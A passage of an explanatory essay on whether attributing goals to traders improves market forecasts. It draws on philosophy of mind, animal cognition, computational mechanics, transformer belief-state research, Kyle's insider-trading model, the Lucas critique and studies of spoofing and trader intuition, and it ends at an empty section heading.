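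A table for the bridge market grows in the same way. Suppose only the opening price affects what the morning buyer does, and it can be any whole number of cents from 1 to 99. Ten mornings then have 99^10 possible price histories, or about 9 × 10^19, and watching her for ten mornings shows what she does in only one of them. Each extra morning multiplies the number of histories by 99.

Somebody has to fill in the other rows. Block's programmers did this by deciding what Aunt Bertha would say, so they did the thinking before anyone switched the machine on. Block compares its performance to that of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A forecaster who fills in the $0.65 row by working out what the morning buyer wants has attributed a goal, even if no goal appears in the finished table.

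Block also described a machine that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in his body. This machine has no rows to fill in, so nobody needs to think about the person's goals at any stage, but it does require the Martians' physics.

### Three hundred links or thirty-five

Real forecasters need a method that works with much less information than the Martians have. Suppose the morning buyer is insuring her ferry business. Her actions depend on 20 kinds of circumstance, such as a fall in bookings, a call from the bank or the builder hiring more workers, and she might take 15 kinds of action, such as buying bridge contracts, buying them on a different exchange or selling a boat. A forecaster who learns separately how every circumstance affects every action has 20 × 15 = 300 links to learn. If the circumstances matter only because they change how much she wants insurance,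 the forecaster has only 35 links to learn, 20 from the circumstances to that desire and 15 from the desire to the actions.

This argument comes from Whiten's *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), which is about animals and young children. Whiten pointed out that mind-reading isn't telepathy, so it must rely on observing behaviour and its context. On his account, an observer starts to read minds when she treats many different cues as signs of one underlying state and uses that state to predict many different actions. He called such a state an intervening variable.

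With two circumstances and two actions, the variable saves nothing, since there are four links either way. With 20 circumstances and 15 actions, it reduces the number of links from 300 to 35. It also helps with new circumstances. Suppose a newspaper reports that the bridge will have no toll. A forecaster who sees that this makes the ferry owner want more insurance has learned one link and can immediately use it to forecast all 15 actions. An extrapolator must learn 15 new links and has no data for any of them.

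The shorter scheme can also be wrong. If the strength of each route is the product of its two links, a toll report that affects one action twice as much as a fall in bookings does must affect all the others twice as much too. The 300 separate links could have any strengths, so they don't have to follow this rule. If the owner's record breaks it, her desire for insurance can't be the only thing connecting her circumstances to her actions.

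Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposed a test for when an observer is entitled to attribute a goal. He imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. An observer has no reason to attribute a goal to this animal, because one trigger and one movement cover everything it does. The observer would have reason to if the animal responded to many different signals with many different movements, and all they had in common was that the movements tended to get it food.

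The morning buyer fails this test if the only evidence is ten purchases at about $0.50. A trader would pass it if she bought bridge contracts on one exchange, moved to another when the first one closed, and sold a boat when the contracts became too expensive on both.

### The same dispute about apes

Chimpanzee researchers have argued for decades about whether intervening variables are evidence of mind-reading. In some of the best-known experiments, a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food and tends to go for the piece the dominant one can't see. Some researchers conclude that the subordinate understands what its rival sees. Others think it has only learned how chimpanzees behave when they are facing food.

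*Snipping or Editing?* explains that both sides appeal to simplicity. Supporters of mind-reading say it accounts for many behaviours that would otherwise each need a separate rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that a chimpanzee that reads minds needs rules about behaviour anyway, because it has to work out what its rival sees from how the rival is standing. A rule that goes directly from the rival's posture to its next action makes the same prediction with one fewer step. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this snipping out an intervening variable.

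Removing the goal makes sense if there is one posture and one action, since one direct link replaces two. It makes less sense for the ferry owner, where 300 direct links would replace 35.

Derek Penn and Povinelli developed a more general version of the sceptical view in 2007. A contribution to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* applies it to intervening variables, arguing that an animal could track such a variable through a combination of cues in behaviour and surroundings, without thinking about a mind. Bennett suggests a possible example in *Thoughts about Thoughts*. An animal that hides something from another may understand only lines of sight, meaning that the other animal is near and nothing stands in between. This variable would connect many circumstances to many actions and save as many links as one about minds, but it concerns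 geometry rather than mental states.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that apes may be "submentalising", or getting the results of mind-reading from more general processes such as attention and memory. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that sceptics need to do more than offer another explanation, and argues that the experiments support mind-reading but not the alternatives. One reason to agree is that people can always invent a rule to fit results they have already seen. Forecasters can avoid this problem by making two forecasts before the trades take place, one that attributes goals to the traders and one that doesn't.

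The sceptics' point still matters for the bridge market. A forecaster might track how many contracts the morning buyer has left to buy. Calling this number the buyer's unfulfilled desire rather than a countdown wouldn't usually change the forecasts.

### What an optimal predictor must tell apart

A branch of physics called computational mechanics gives an exact answer to what a perfect forecaster needs. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced its main idea in 1989. Take two possible pasts, *a* and *b*. They belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next:

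P(future | a) = P(future | b)

A forecaster who treats two pasts from different causal states as the same will get the probabilities wrong for at least one of them, while separating two pasts from the same causal state won't improve her forecasts. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved in 2001 that every optimal predictor must at least distinguish all the causal states from one another.

Suppose every trader in the bridge market buys 100 contracts each morning until she has as many as she wants, and then never buys again. Half want 500 contracts and half want 1,000. A forecaster sees one trader's complete record.

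| Record so far | Correct forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Three purchases | Two more, then an even chance of another five |
| Five purchases | An even chance of five more or none |
| Six purchases | Four more |
| Five purchases, then a morning with none | No more |
| Ten purchases | No more |

The forecaster has to distinguish five purchases from six, because the sixth shows that the trader wants 1,000. She doesn't need to distinguish the last two records, even though the traders wanted different amounts, because neither will buy again. She can't distinguish two traders who have each bought three times, even if they want different amounts. There are eleven causal states, one for each number of purchases from zero to nine and one for traders who have finished.

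An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish between two traders with different goals if their records reveal the difference and it affects what they will do next. But the predictor doesn't have to represent the difference as one of goals. A counter that runs from zero to nine, with an extra setting for "finished", would forecast these traders perfectly.

The same is true of Block's table and the Martians' physics. The table has different answers in the rows for five and six purchases. The Martians' model places particles differently for a trader who plans to continue than for one who plans to stop. Neither can forecast correctly without including the difference in some form.

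Real forecasters are not optimal, and many don't need to be. A market maker who treats all morning buyers alike will make some avoidable errors, but the spread may easily cover the losses.

### Looking for these states inside a network

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for something similar inside trained networks. They trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by small random processes, each with a hidden state that changes from step to step. The best way to predict these sequences is to keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. Any two pasts that lead to the same probabilities also lead to the same forecasts, so these probabilities can be used in place of causal states.

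With three hidden states, each set of probabilities for them corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one process, the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a network only to predict symbols, then recovered the fractal by fitting a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle. They also found that networks can distinguish pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. In a 2025 follow-up, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers calculate the probabilities of the hidden states by combining evidence from earlier symbols in parallel, which leads to a constrained version of the step-by-step calculation.

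This is good evidence that training a network to predict can lead it to track hidden states. But the hidden states in these experiments were not goals, and the researchers knew what to look for because they had built the processes. A network trained on real order flow might have a similar state for an unfinished purchase, but that state could be a countdown rather than a goal.

To tell whether the state represents a goal, researchers could change how much each contract pays. Suppose the exchange replaces every $1 bridge contract with two that pay $0.50 each. A trader who wanted to receive $1,000 if the bridge opens now needs 2,000 contracts instead of 1,000. A network that represents her goal should predict that she will keep buying after 1,000, while a network with only a countdown would predict that she will stop there, unless its data included similar replacements. The network that represents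 her goal should also predict that she will stop early if she buys some of her insurance elsewhere.

Researchers could also intervene on the state by changing it from "wants 1,000" to "wants 2,000". If the state is an intervening variable, the network's forecasts of all the relevant actions should change together, including those on exchanges where she has never traded. If only the forecast for tomorrow morning changed, the state would be closer to one of the 300 links.

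### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg developed a way to tell from behaviour alone whether it helps to attribute goals to something. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), they describe a device by what it does in response to each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. They then use Bayes' rule to compare the two kinds of description:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(agent) × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour)

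Here P(behaviour | agent) averages over all the goals the agent might have, and P(behaviour | device) averages over all the ways a device might respond. This method was tried on the paths of objects moving around a simple grid.

The method also works for a trader who can buy, sell or wait. Suppose that if she is a device, she has a separate rule for each circumstance, and each rule is equally likely to prescribe any of the three actions. If she is an agent, she has one of 60 equally likely goals. Each goal has a best action in every circumstance, and in any one circumstance that action is buying for a third of the goals. Either way, she follows her rule or goal 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two actions at random.

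Suppose she buys on ten mornings in the same circumstances. A third of the possible devices have a rule to buy in those circumstances, and a third of the possible goals would lead an agent to buy. The record is equally likely whether she is a device or an agent, so it is not evidence for either.

If she instead acts in ten different circumstances and does what one particular goal recommends every time, the probability of this record is (1/3)^10 for a device, or about 1 in 59,000. For an agent, it is at least (1/60) × 0.9^10, or about 1 in 170. The record therefore favours the agent by more than 300 to 1. As with Bennett's test, the evidence comes from the variety of circumstances, because repeating the same one a thousand times would make no difference.

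However, the result depends on which devices are in the comparison. "Buy below $0.60 and sell above it" is a simple rule that makes no reference to goals, yet it fits the trades of a profit-seeker who thinks the contract is worth $0.60 as well as her goal does. If the comparison included such rules, the advantage of the agent hypothesis might disappear. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

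The comparison also covers only the circumstances in the record. In a discussion of *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, one reader asks why a system that has so far been predictable by attributing a goal to it should remain so in very different circumstances. Answering that requires a further reason to think the goal will still guide what the system does.

### Why did she buy?

A forecaster who is sure that a trader has goals still has to work out what they are. Suppose someone buys 100 bridge contracts at $0.51. The buyer could be the engineer, who knows the inspection result, or the ferry owner, who is buying insurance. The buyer could also be a broker who has no opinion about the bridge and is following a client's instructions.

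The market maker should raise the estimate of the bridge's chances after the engineer's purchase but not after the ferry owner's. The broker's purchase is only as informative as the client's reasons, which the broker may not know. But all three orders look the same in the order book. Later behaviour might help distinguish them, since the ferry owner would probably stop buying if she sold her boats, but the market maker has to set the next price first.

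Mistakes make this harder. Dennett's method starts by assuming that people are rational, but Stich objects that people don't normally deal with errors that way. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes the boy is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. Similarly, if the morning buyer suddenly orders 1,000 contracts instead of 100, she may have heard some news or typed an extra zero.

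Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how deep this problem goes in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They treat a person as a combination of a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns the goal into a policy, π. The policy specifies what the person would do in every circumstance:

π = p(R)

An observer can see at most a trader's policy, and many combinations of goal and planner produce the same policy. Suppose a trader thinks a contract is worth $0.60, buys below that price and sells above it. The obvious explanation is that she wants to make money and is competent. She would behave the same way if she wanted to lose money but always did the opposite of what would achieve it, if she had no goals and followed a fixed rule, or if she were perfectly rational and simply enjoyed buying below $0.60 and selling above it.

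Watching her for longer can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same orders in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some of the strange combinations are about as simple as any that fit. An observer has to assume something that the behaviour doesn't show, for example that traders usually want to make money.

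This is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the trader get what she wants, because they might help her lose money when she wants to make it. It matters less to forecasters. If they knew the trader's whole policy, they could predict her perfectly using any of the four explanations. In practice they know only a small part of it and have to guess the rest from assumptions about people's usual goals and mistakes. They can test those assumptions on other traders, whose records may include circumstances that this trader hasn't faced.

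In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts mostly agree, and both predict her well. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Dennett thought there might then be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs. Two forecasters could be in the same position with the morning buyer if one thinks she is insuring a ferry and sometimes speculates, while the other thinks she is a speculator who sometimes gets nervous. A trader who has to bet on what the buyer does next can weight both forecasts by how well each has done so far.

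## When do past patterns mislead about what a trader will do next?

A forecaster who weights two methods by how well each has done so far assumes that tomorrow's market will be like those she has seen. If the market changes, a trader with the same goal may start to act differently, and the method with the better record may be the wrong one to trust. Kyle's 1985 model, in which an insider hides her orders among random ones, lets us calculate how large the mistake would be.

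### How much should an insider buy?

Suppose the engineer learns the result of every bridge inspection a day before the public does. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, she trades once before each announcement. She knows that the contract is worth v more than the current price p₀ (v is negative if the news is bad), and she orders x contracts. Noise traders order a random amount u, which averages zero. The market makers see only the total, y = x + u, and set one price for everybody:

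p = p₀ + λy

Here λ is the price impact. The engineer expects her order to raise the price by λx, so she expects to make v − λx on each contract, and altogether

(v − λx)x

A larger order earns money on more contracts but leaves less profit on each. One more contract adds about v − 2λx to her expected profit, so she should keep adding contracts until that reaches zero:

x = v/(2λ)

On average, this order moves the price halfway to the true value. *Liquidity Premium and Investment Horizons* (2026) gives the trader's expected profit as v²/(4λ).

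The market makers choose λ. Competition forces them to set the price equal to the contract's average value given the total order. Suppose the contract's value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_v, and the noise traders' total follows one with standard deviation σ_u. *Informed Trading model with quantum walks* (2026) shows that only one price impact is then consistent with the engineer's best order:

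λ = σ_v/(2σ_u)

If inspections tend to change the value a lot, the market makers risk losing more to the engineer, so λ is higher. If noise traders order a lot, any given order is less likely to be hers, so λ is lower.

In the bridge market, suppose σ_v is 10 cents and σ_u is 10 lots of 100 contracts. Then λ is 10/(2 × 10), or 0.5 cents per lot. If the engineer knows that the contract is worth 10 cents more than its price, she orders 10/(2 × 0.5) = 10 lots, or 1,000 contracts. The price rises by 5 cents on average, and she expects to make $50. Whatever the news, her best order is 100 contracts for each cent. (A real bridge contract can't follow a bell curve exactly, because its price has to stay between zero and $1.)

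### When the noise doubles

Suppose a forecaster has compared the engineer's past orders with the announcements that followed, and the orders fit the pattern of 100 contracts per cent perfectly. Then a television series about the bridge attracts people who bet on it for fun, and the standard deviation of the noise traders' total doubles. (If they bet independently, this takes four times as many noise traders.) Once the market makers have adjusted, λ is 0.25.

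| | Before the series | After the series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of noise orders | 1,000 contracts | 2,000 contracts |
| Price impact of 100 contracts | 0.5 cents | 0.25 cents |
| Engineer's order if the contract is worth 10 cents more | 1,000 contracts | 2,000 contracts |
| Average rise in the price | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Engineer's expected profit | $50 | $100 |

The engineer now orders 2,000 contracts, but someone who extrapolates from her record still predicts 1,000. Knowing the new λ and that she wants to make as much money as possible is enough to predict the correct number.

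But anyone who only wants to forecast the price can still use the old pattern, because the price still rises by 5 cents on average. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give the general rule that multiplying the noise by any number multiplies every order by the same number and divides the price impact by it, so prices stay the same. A trader who plans to resell tomorrow could therefore ignore the television series, but someone trying to predict the engineer's orders would have to take it into account.

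The extrapolator went wrong because she had seen only one level of noise, so a more varied record would also have helped her. If the noise had sometimes been 500 contracts and sometimes 1,500, she would have seen the engineer order 500 and 1,500 contracts on the same news. She could then have extended the line between noise and orders to a noise level of 2,000 without knowing why it was straight.

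### Learning the price impact without modelling the insider

The market makers also have to make a forecast, since they need to know what the total order implies about the contract's value. They can do this without knowing that the engineer exists. Kyle's λ is the slope of an ordinary regression line, with the contract's later value (z) on one axis and the total order (y) on the other:

λ = cov(z, y)/var(y)

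Before the series, the covariance is 100 and the variance is 200, so the slope is 0.5. A market maker could estimate this slope by recording each day's total order and the value after the announcement, then fitting a line. *Deep Investing in Kyle's Single Period Model* (2020) uses neural networks for both the market maker and the insider, and trains the market maker's network to reduce an error defined from its pricing rule.

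Learning λ this way takes a lot of data. With these numbers, the standard error of the slope is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of inspections, so reducing it to 0.05, a tenth of the true λ, takes about 100 inspections.

When the noise doubles, the old slope of 0.5 is wrong, but the market makers can correct it with new data. Until they do, the engineer still orders 1,000 contracts when the contract is worth 10 cents more, because her best order depends on λ and not directly on the noise. When the market makers rerun the regression, they get 100/500, or 0.2. Once they use 0.2, the engineer's best order becomes 2,500. The next regression gives 0.244, and the one after that gives 0.250.

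So market makers who only fit lines can reach the new equilibrium in three rounds without thinking about what anyone wants. But each round needs enough inspections to measure the slope, and nobody inspects a bridge hundreds of times before it opens. Someone who worked out how the engineer would respond could calculate 0.25 immediately.

### The Lucas critique

Economists know the extrapolator's problem as the Lucas critique. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments compared possible policies using statistical models that relied on past relationships, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on decisions people had made while expecting the old policies to continue, so a new policy could change the relationships. Forecasters should therefore model what people want and what limits them, and work out how they would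 respond to the new policy. In the bridge market, a change can break the "100 contracts per cent" relationship without changing the engineer's wish to make money.

This argument shows that past relationships can break, but not how often they do. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined the evidence in every article that a large citation index listed as citing Lucas's paper, and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. They also illustrated a test of the critique using British data on the demand for money. The result counted against the critique, and they reported that many other studies had found similar results.

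The test checks whether a relationship stays the same when conditions change. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, tried it on data from a model economy and concluded that it can't detect relationships that change in small samples. Failing to find such relationships is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

In the bridge market, a conventional test could miss a halving of the price impact. Suppose someone estimates λ from ten inspections before the television series and ten after everybody has adjusted. The true values differ by 0.25, but the difference between the estimates has a standard error of about 0.18, so the test would usually find no significant change.

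Forecasts based on goals can fail for a similar reason. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that the models Lucas and his followers preferred assume people carry out their best plans in an equilibrium, so the models' estimates are unreliable if the equilibrium doesn't come about.

In the bridge market, someone who predicts that the engineer will order 2,000 contracts as soon as the series begins assumes that the market makers have already adjusted. While the market makers still use a λ of 0.5, the engineer keeps ordering 1,000, and someone who extrapolates from past orders is right. *Do fundamentals shape the price response?* (2021) describes a version of Kyle's model with many rounds of trading, in which the insider and the market maker know each other's strategies exactly. Real traders have to learn each other's strategies, and until they do, a forecaster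 who knows the engineer's goal still needs to measure the λ that the market makers are using.

### Players who learn preferences and players who learn games

The television series was a single change, but if new situations keep arriving, a trader who learns each one separately may never catch up. In *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2014; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2016), Robalino and Robson proved a theorem about when continuing novelty gives an advantage to players who learn what others want.

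In the simplest version of their game, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes are drawn at random from a pool, and new outcomes join the pool over time. Each player knows how much every outcome is worth to her, but not to anyone else. Everyone can see the others' past choices.

Suppose going left leads to the first player's best or worst outcome, and going right leads to one of the two in between. She should go left only if the second player prefers her best outcome to her worst. If she knows nothing about the second player's preferences, she can do no better in games like this than to choose at random.

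The theorem compares two kinds of player. Naive players learn each game separately. They can have any level of skill in familiar games, but in a new one they decide using only their own payoffs. Sophisticated players keep track of which outcomes others prefer and use that knowledge in new games. After each round, the most successful strategy becomes more common.

The sophisticated players have far less to learn. With 100 outcomes in the pool, there are 100⁴ ways to fill the four places, which makes 100 million games, but only 4,950 pairs of outcomes for someone to rank. Adding one more outcome creates about four million new games but only 100 new pairs.

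Robalino and Robson describe the pace of change with a number α. When the pool has m outcomes, people play about m^α games before the next outcome arrives. If α is 2 and the pool has 100 outcomes, they play about 10,000 games, which is enough to reveal most of the new preferences. But they have played fewer than a million games since the beginning, so at most 1% of the possible games have come up. The naive players therefore still face new games nearly all the time, while the sophisticated players already know most of what they need.

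With two choices at each turn, the theorem holds for any α between 1 and 3. With A choices, the upper limit is A² − 1. Over time, almost everyone who has to predict a later player ends up using one sophisticated strategy, which picks the best move given what the later players want. This remains true if learning others' preferences slightly reduces a player's payoff in every game. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too quickly even for the sophisticated players. If it is above the upper limit, naive players in at least one role have seen most of their games before, so they may do as well as sophisticated players, or better if sophistication reduces payoffs.

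Sophisticated players don't have to think about minds to get this advantage. Robalino and Robson say that both kinds of player could be "zombies" in the philosophical sense, since only how they use what they have observed matters. A table of each player's choices between pairs of outcomes would be enough. It would connect many observations to many predictions, as the ferry owner's desire for insurance did.

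Some of the theorem's other assumptions fit markets poorly. It assumes that players come from large populations and meet at random, so nobody can gain by misleading others about what she wants. Robalino and Robson note that with only one player in each role, a player might act against her preferences to influence what others learned. The engineer has this incentive because her profit depends on hiding what she knows. The theorem also assumes that players can see which options each player had and which she chose, but traders can see neither in an anonymous order book.

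### New people or new circumstances?

Robalino and Robson's players exist only in a mathematical model. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested how well different methods predict real people in new settings, using data on 44 groups of experimental subjects from 14 papers. The subjects considered simple lotteries, such as an even chance of $10 or nothing, and reported the certain amount of money they valued as much as each lottery. Each group gave about 2,750 answers on average.

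Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two machine-learning methods. In expected utility theory, a person wants money, may value each extra dollar less than the last, and weighs each prize by its probability. In cumulative prospect theory, the person may also distort the probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods, a random forest and kernel regression, fit patterns in the answers without any assumptions about what people want.

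They first trained and tested each method on the same group, holding back a tenth of the answers at a time for the test. Both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's average error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another. To allow for groups that were hard to predict, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group's answers. With the top and bottom 5% of cases left out, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest transferred as well as prospect theory in its best cases, but its worst failures were much larger.

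The random forest had trouble with new lotteries rather than new people. Andrews and colleagues checked this by looking at 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had answered questions about the same 27 lotteries. Across these groups, the economic models no longer had smaller errors than the random forest.

They explain why with an example. Suppose a person says that an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth $3 to her. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected utility model uses the answer to estimate how much she dislikes risk. Now suppose she is offered a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10. The tree still predicts $3, although she can't get less than $10. The expected utility model predicts about $10.80, close to her answer of $11 in the example.

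The same distinction helps explain why Sirignano and Cont's network could forecast stocks that were not in its training data. The companies were new, but their order books probably looked much like those it was trained on. The television series is the opposite case, because the engineer is the same but her record doesn't cover her circumstances.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. When Andrews and colleagues trained the methods on three groups instead of one, the economic models' advantage shrank. Prospect theory, which predicted better than expected utility theory within groups, assumes that people pursue a goal but systematically misjudge probabilities. And choosing a price for a lottery is easier to predict than trading, because nobody is trying to fool the forecaster.

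### Orders that nobody means to fill

Some traders deliberately create misleading patterns. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) defines spoofing as placing large orders that the trader doesn't intend to fill, to make others think there is strong interest in buying or selling. Suppose someone owns 100 bridge contracts and wants to sell them at a higher price. She places an order to buy 2,000 contracts a cent below the best bid. Some traders have learned that prices tend to rise after a long queue of buyers forms, so they raise their bids. She sells them her 100 contracts and cancels the large order.

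US law has banned spoofing since 2010. In 2015, the Department of Justice brought 22 criminal charges, including fraud and market manipulation, against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. According to Wang and Wellman, before the Flash Crash of May 2010 he had allegedly used a program to place orders betting about $200 million that the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. US stock indexes collapsed and quickly recovered in the crash, but later research cast doubt on whether he caused it.

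In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, a longer study with the same main title, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) simulated markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some ignored the order book and added a random margin to their own estimate of the asset's value. Others learned from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted, much like the programs that Gjerstad and Shachat tested. The traders could choose among eleven versions of these strategies, and Wang and colleagues searched for combinations in which nobody would gain by switching.

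Without a spoofer, at least some traders learned from the order book in most of the market conditions, which generally brought prices closer to the asset's true value. Wang and colleagues then added a spoofer who kept an order to buy 200 units just below the best bid. The ordinary traders bought and sold one unit at a time, so their orders always reached the best bid first, and the spoofer moved the large order before anyone could trade with it.

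Prices rose, and the total gains of the traders who learned from the order book fell by an average of 184 in the smaller markets and 238 in the larger ones. These losses were about 1% and 0.5% of the largest total gain that all the ordinary traders could have made. The traders who ignored the order book gained 19 and 40. In a separate simulation, *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) also found that spoofing hurt the ten traders who used the order book to predict short-term price moves. Larger false orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

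When Wang and colleagues let traders change their strategies in response to the spoofer, fewer of them learned from the order book, but some still did in most conditions. Markets with these learners still produced larger total gains than markets without them. A pattern can therefore be useful on average even when traders know that somebody is exploiting it.

The danger from spoofing is probably greatest in small markets. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that in simulated markets, spoofing was much less profitable and harmed other traders less when there were plenty of orders to trade against. The thin order books that Lejmi describes on Polymarket would give traders less protection.

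These simulations compare traders who learn from the order book with traders who ignore it, so they don't show that attributing goals would have protected anyone. A trader who sees an order for 2,000 contracts and concludes that the buyer wants 2,000 contracts has attributed a goal but has still been fooled. To avoid this, she would need to consider that the buyer might want others to see the order. That is hard to tell from the order book. A study cited by Wang and colleagues found that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on NASDAQ, half of them within a second, so she can infer little from a quick cancellation about why someone placed the order.

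An extrapolator could try to learn from past cases what spoofing looks like, but Wang and colleagues say there are too few labelled examples to train a reliable detector. They instead tested having the exchange hide the best few prices on each side of the order book. This made spoofing much less effective, but hiding too many prices also made it harder for honest traders to learn anything useful.

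### When the goal is the wrong guide

Attributing goals to a trader helps predict what they will do in a new situation only if they respond to it. Suppose the engineer uses a program that always orders 100 contracts per cent and never checks λ. When the noise doubles, it still orders 1,000 contracts on news worth 10 cents. The extrapolator predicts this exactly, while someone who assumes the engineer maximises her profit predicts 2,000. Some artificial traders behave this way, including language models that Tran and Yu found to ignore the depth of the market.

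Many people who trade for someone else also have a fixed amount to trade. A broker whose client has asked for 1,000 contracts by Friday will buy 1,000 whether λ, the price impact per contract, is 0.5 or 0.25. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) describes Kyle's model as a good starting point for understanding why orders move prices, but says it doesn't realistically predict how much they do. Among other changes, it suggests replacing the model's insider, who has unlimited money, with a trader who has decided in advance how much to trade.

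A forecaster who doesn't know whether the engineer uses a fixed rule can combine the two predictions. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the engineer will adjust to the new λ and order 2,000 contracts, and a 30% chance that she will order 1,000, predicting 1,700 gives the smallest average squared error. That prediction will be wrong either way, but the engineer's first order after the change should show whether she uses a fixed rule.

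Knowing the right goal may not be enough either. Suppose a second engineer starts receiving the inspection results before the television series begins. According to Tran and Yu, when two informed traders compete, each should order about 71% as much as one trader would alone. A forecaster who doesn't know about the second engineer therefore predicts 1,000 contracts from the first instead of about 710. If the two agreed to maximize their combined profit and share it, and λ stayed the same as when they competed, each would order about 530. The engineers want to make money in every case, so the forecaster also needs to know how many rivals they have and whether they are cooperating.

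The market maker can lose more from attributing the wrong goal than from attributing none. Suppose the total order is 1,000 contracts, λ is 0.5, and the whole order comes from either the engineer or the ferry owner. If the market maker concludes that it came from the engineer, he should estimate that the contract is worth 10 cents more than its price. If it came from the ferry owner, that estimate is 10 cents too high. The regression's estimate is 5 cents above the price, which is wrong by 5 cents in either case. Attributing the order to the engineer gives a lower average squared error than the regression only if the chance that it came from her is above 75%.

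## Do people who are good at reading intentions forecast markets better?

A market maker who receives an order for 1,000 contracts wants to know whether it came from the engineer or the ferry owner, and some people may be better at guessing. Psychologists have tests of theory of mind, the capacity to infer what others want, believe and intend. If attributing goals helps people forecast markets, those who score higher on these tests should forecast better.

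### Watching a market with insiders

Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts (2010), in *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"*, tested this with recordings of students trading for real money. According to the paper's *Internet Appendix*, 20 students traded a stock in five-minute sessions. At the end of each session, the stock paid a random dividend of up to 50 cents. Without further information, the stock was worth about 25 cents.

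In 11 of the 13 sessions, between 2 and 16 of the students were insiders, who had an estimate within 10 cents of the true dividend. An insider with an estimate of 40 cents knew the dividend would be at least 30, so she could profit by buying at 25, and her purchases tended to raise the price. In the other two sessions nobody had an estimate, so a rise in the price was not evidence of a high dividend.

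The researchers replayed the sessions to 18 other people in a brain scanner. Each viewer learned whether the session had insiders, then bet on either the stock or its mirror image, which paid 50 cents minus the stock's dividend. The offers appeared as circles that grew and shrank, blue for buying and red for selling. A circle turned green when somebody traded. Viewers couldn't trade, but they had to press a key at every trade to show they were paying attention.

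Bruguier and colleagues looked for parts of the brain whose activity increased as the price moved away from 25 cents, and increased more strongly when there were insiders. The largest such area was in the paracingulate cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, which is often active when people think about others' intentions. Smaller areas included parts of the amygdala and insula, which are involved in emotion. Areas associated with arithmetic and logic showed no difference. But only two sessions had no insiders, so a peculiarity of either one could look like an effect of insiders.

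The scans suggested that theory of mind might explain who forecasts well, so Bruguier and colleagues gave four paid tasks to a new group of 43 people (the group size is from Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2021, *Forecasting Skills in Experimental Markets*). In the market task, the replay paused every ten seconds, according to the participants' instructions, or every five, according to a later review, *Perception of intentionality in investor attitudes towards financial risks* (Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty, 2018). Participants earned $1 each time they correctly predicted whether the next price would be higher, lower or the same. The review also reports how success in this task correlated with success in the other three.

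| Task | What participants did | Correlation with success in the market task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving shapes | Predicted whether two shapes in a film would move closer together or further apart | 0.35 |
| Eyes | Chose which of four words best described the look in a person's eyes, 36 times | 0.30 |
| Riddles | Answered seven questions in mathematics and logic | None found |

The moving-shapes task comes from a film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. Most people who watch it see a large triangle bullying a small one until a circle steps in. Imagining that the triangles have goals makes their movements easier to predict.

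A correlation of 0.35 means the moving-shapes score accounts for about 12% of the variation in forecasting success. With 43 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. For the eye test, the range is about zero to 0.55.

The lack of correlation with the riddles is also weak evidence. Seven questions can't distinguish finely between people, and Corgnet and colleagues point out that questions like these measure whether people resist a tempting wrong answer more than how intelligent they are. In one of them, Johnny's mother has three children, the first two are named April and May, and people have to name the third.

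### Hidden minds or hidden numbers?

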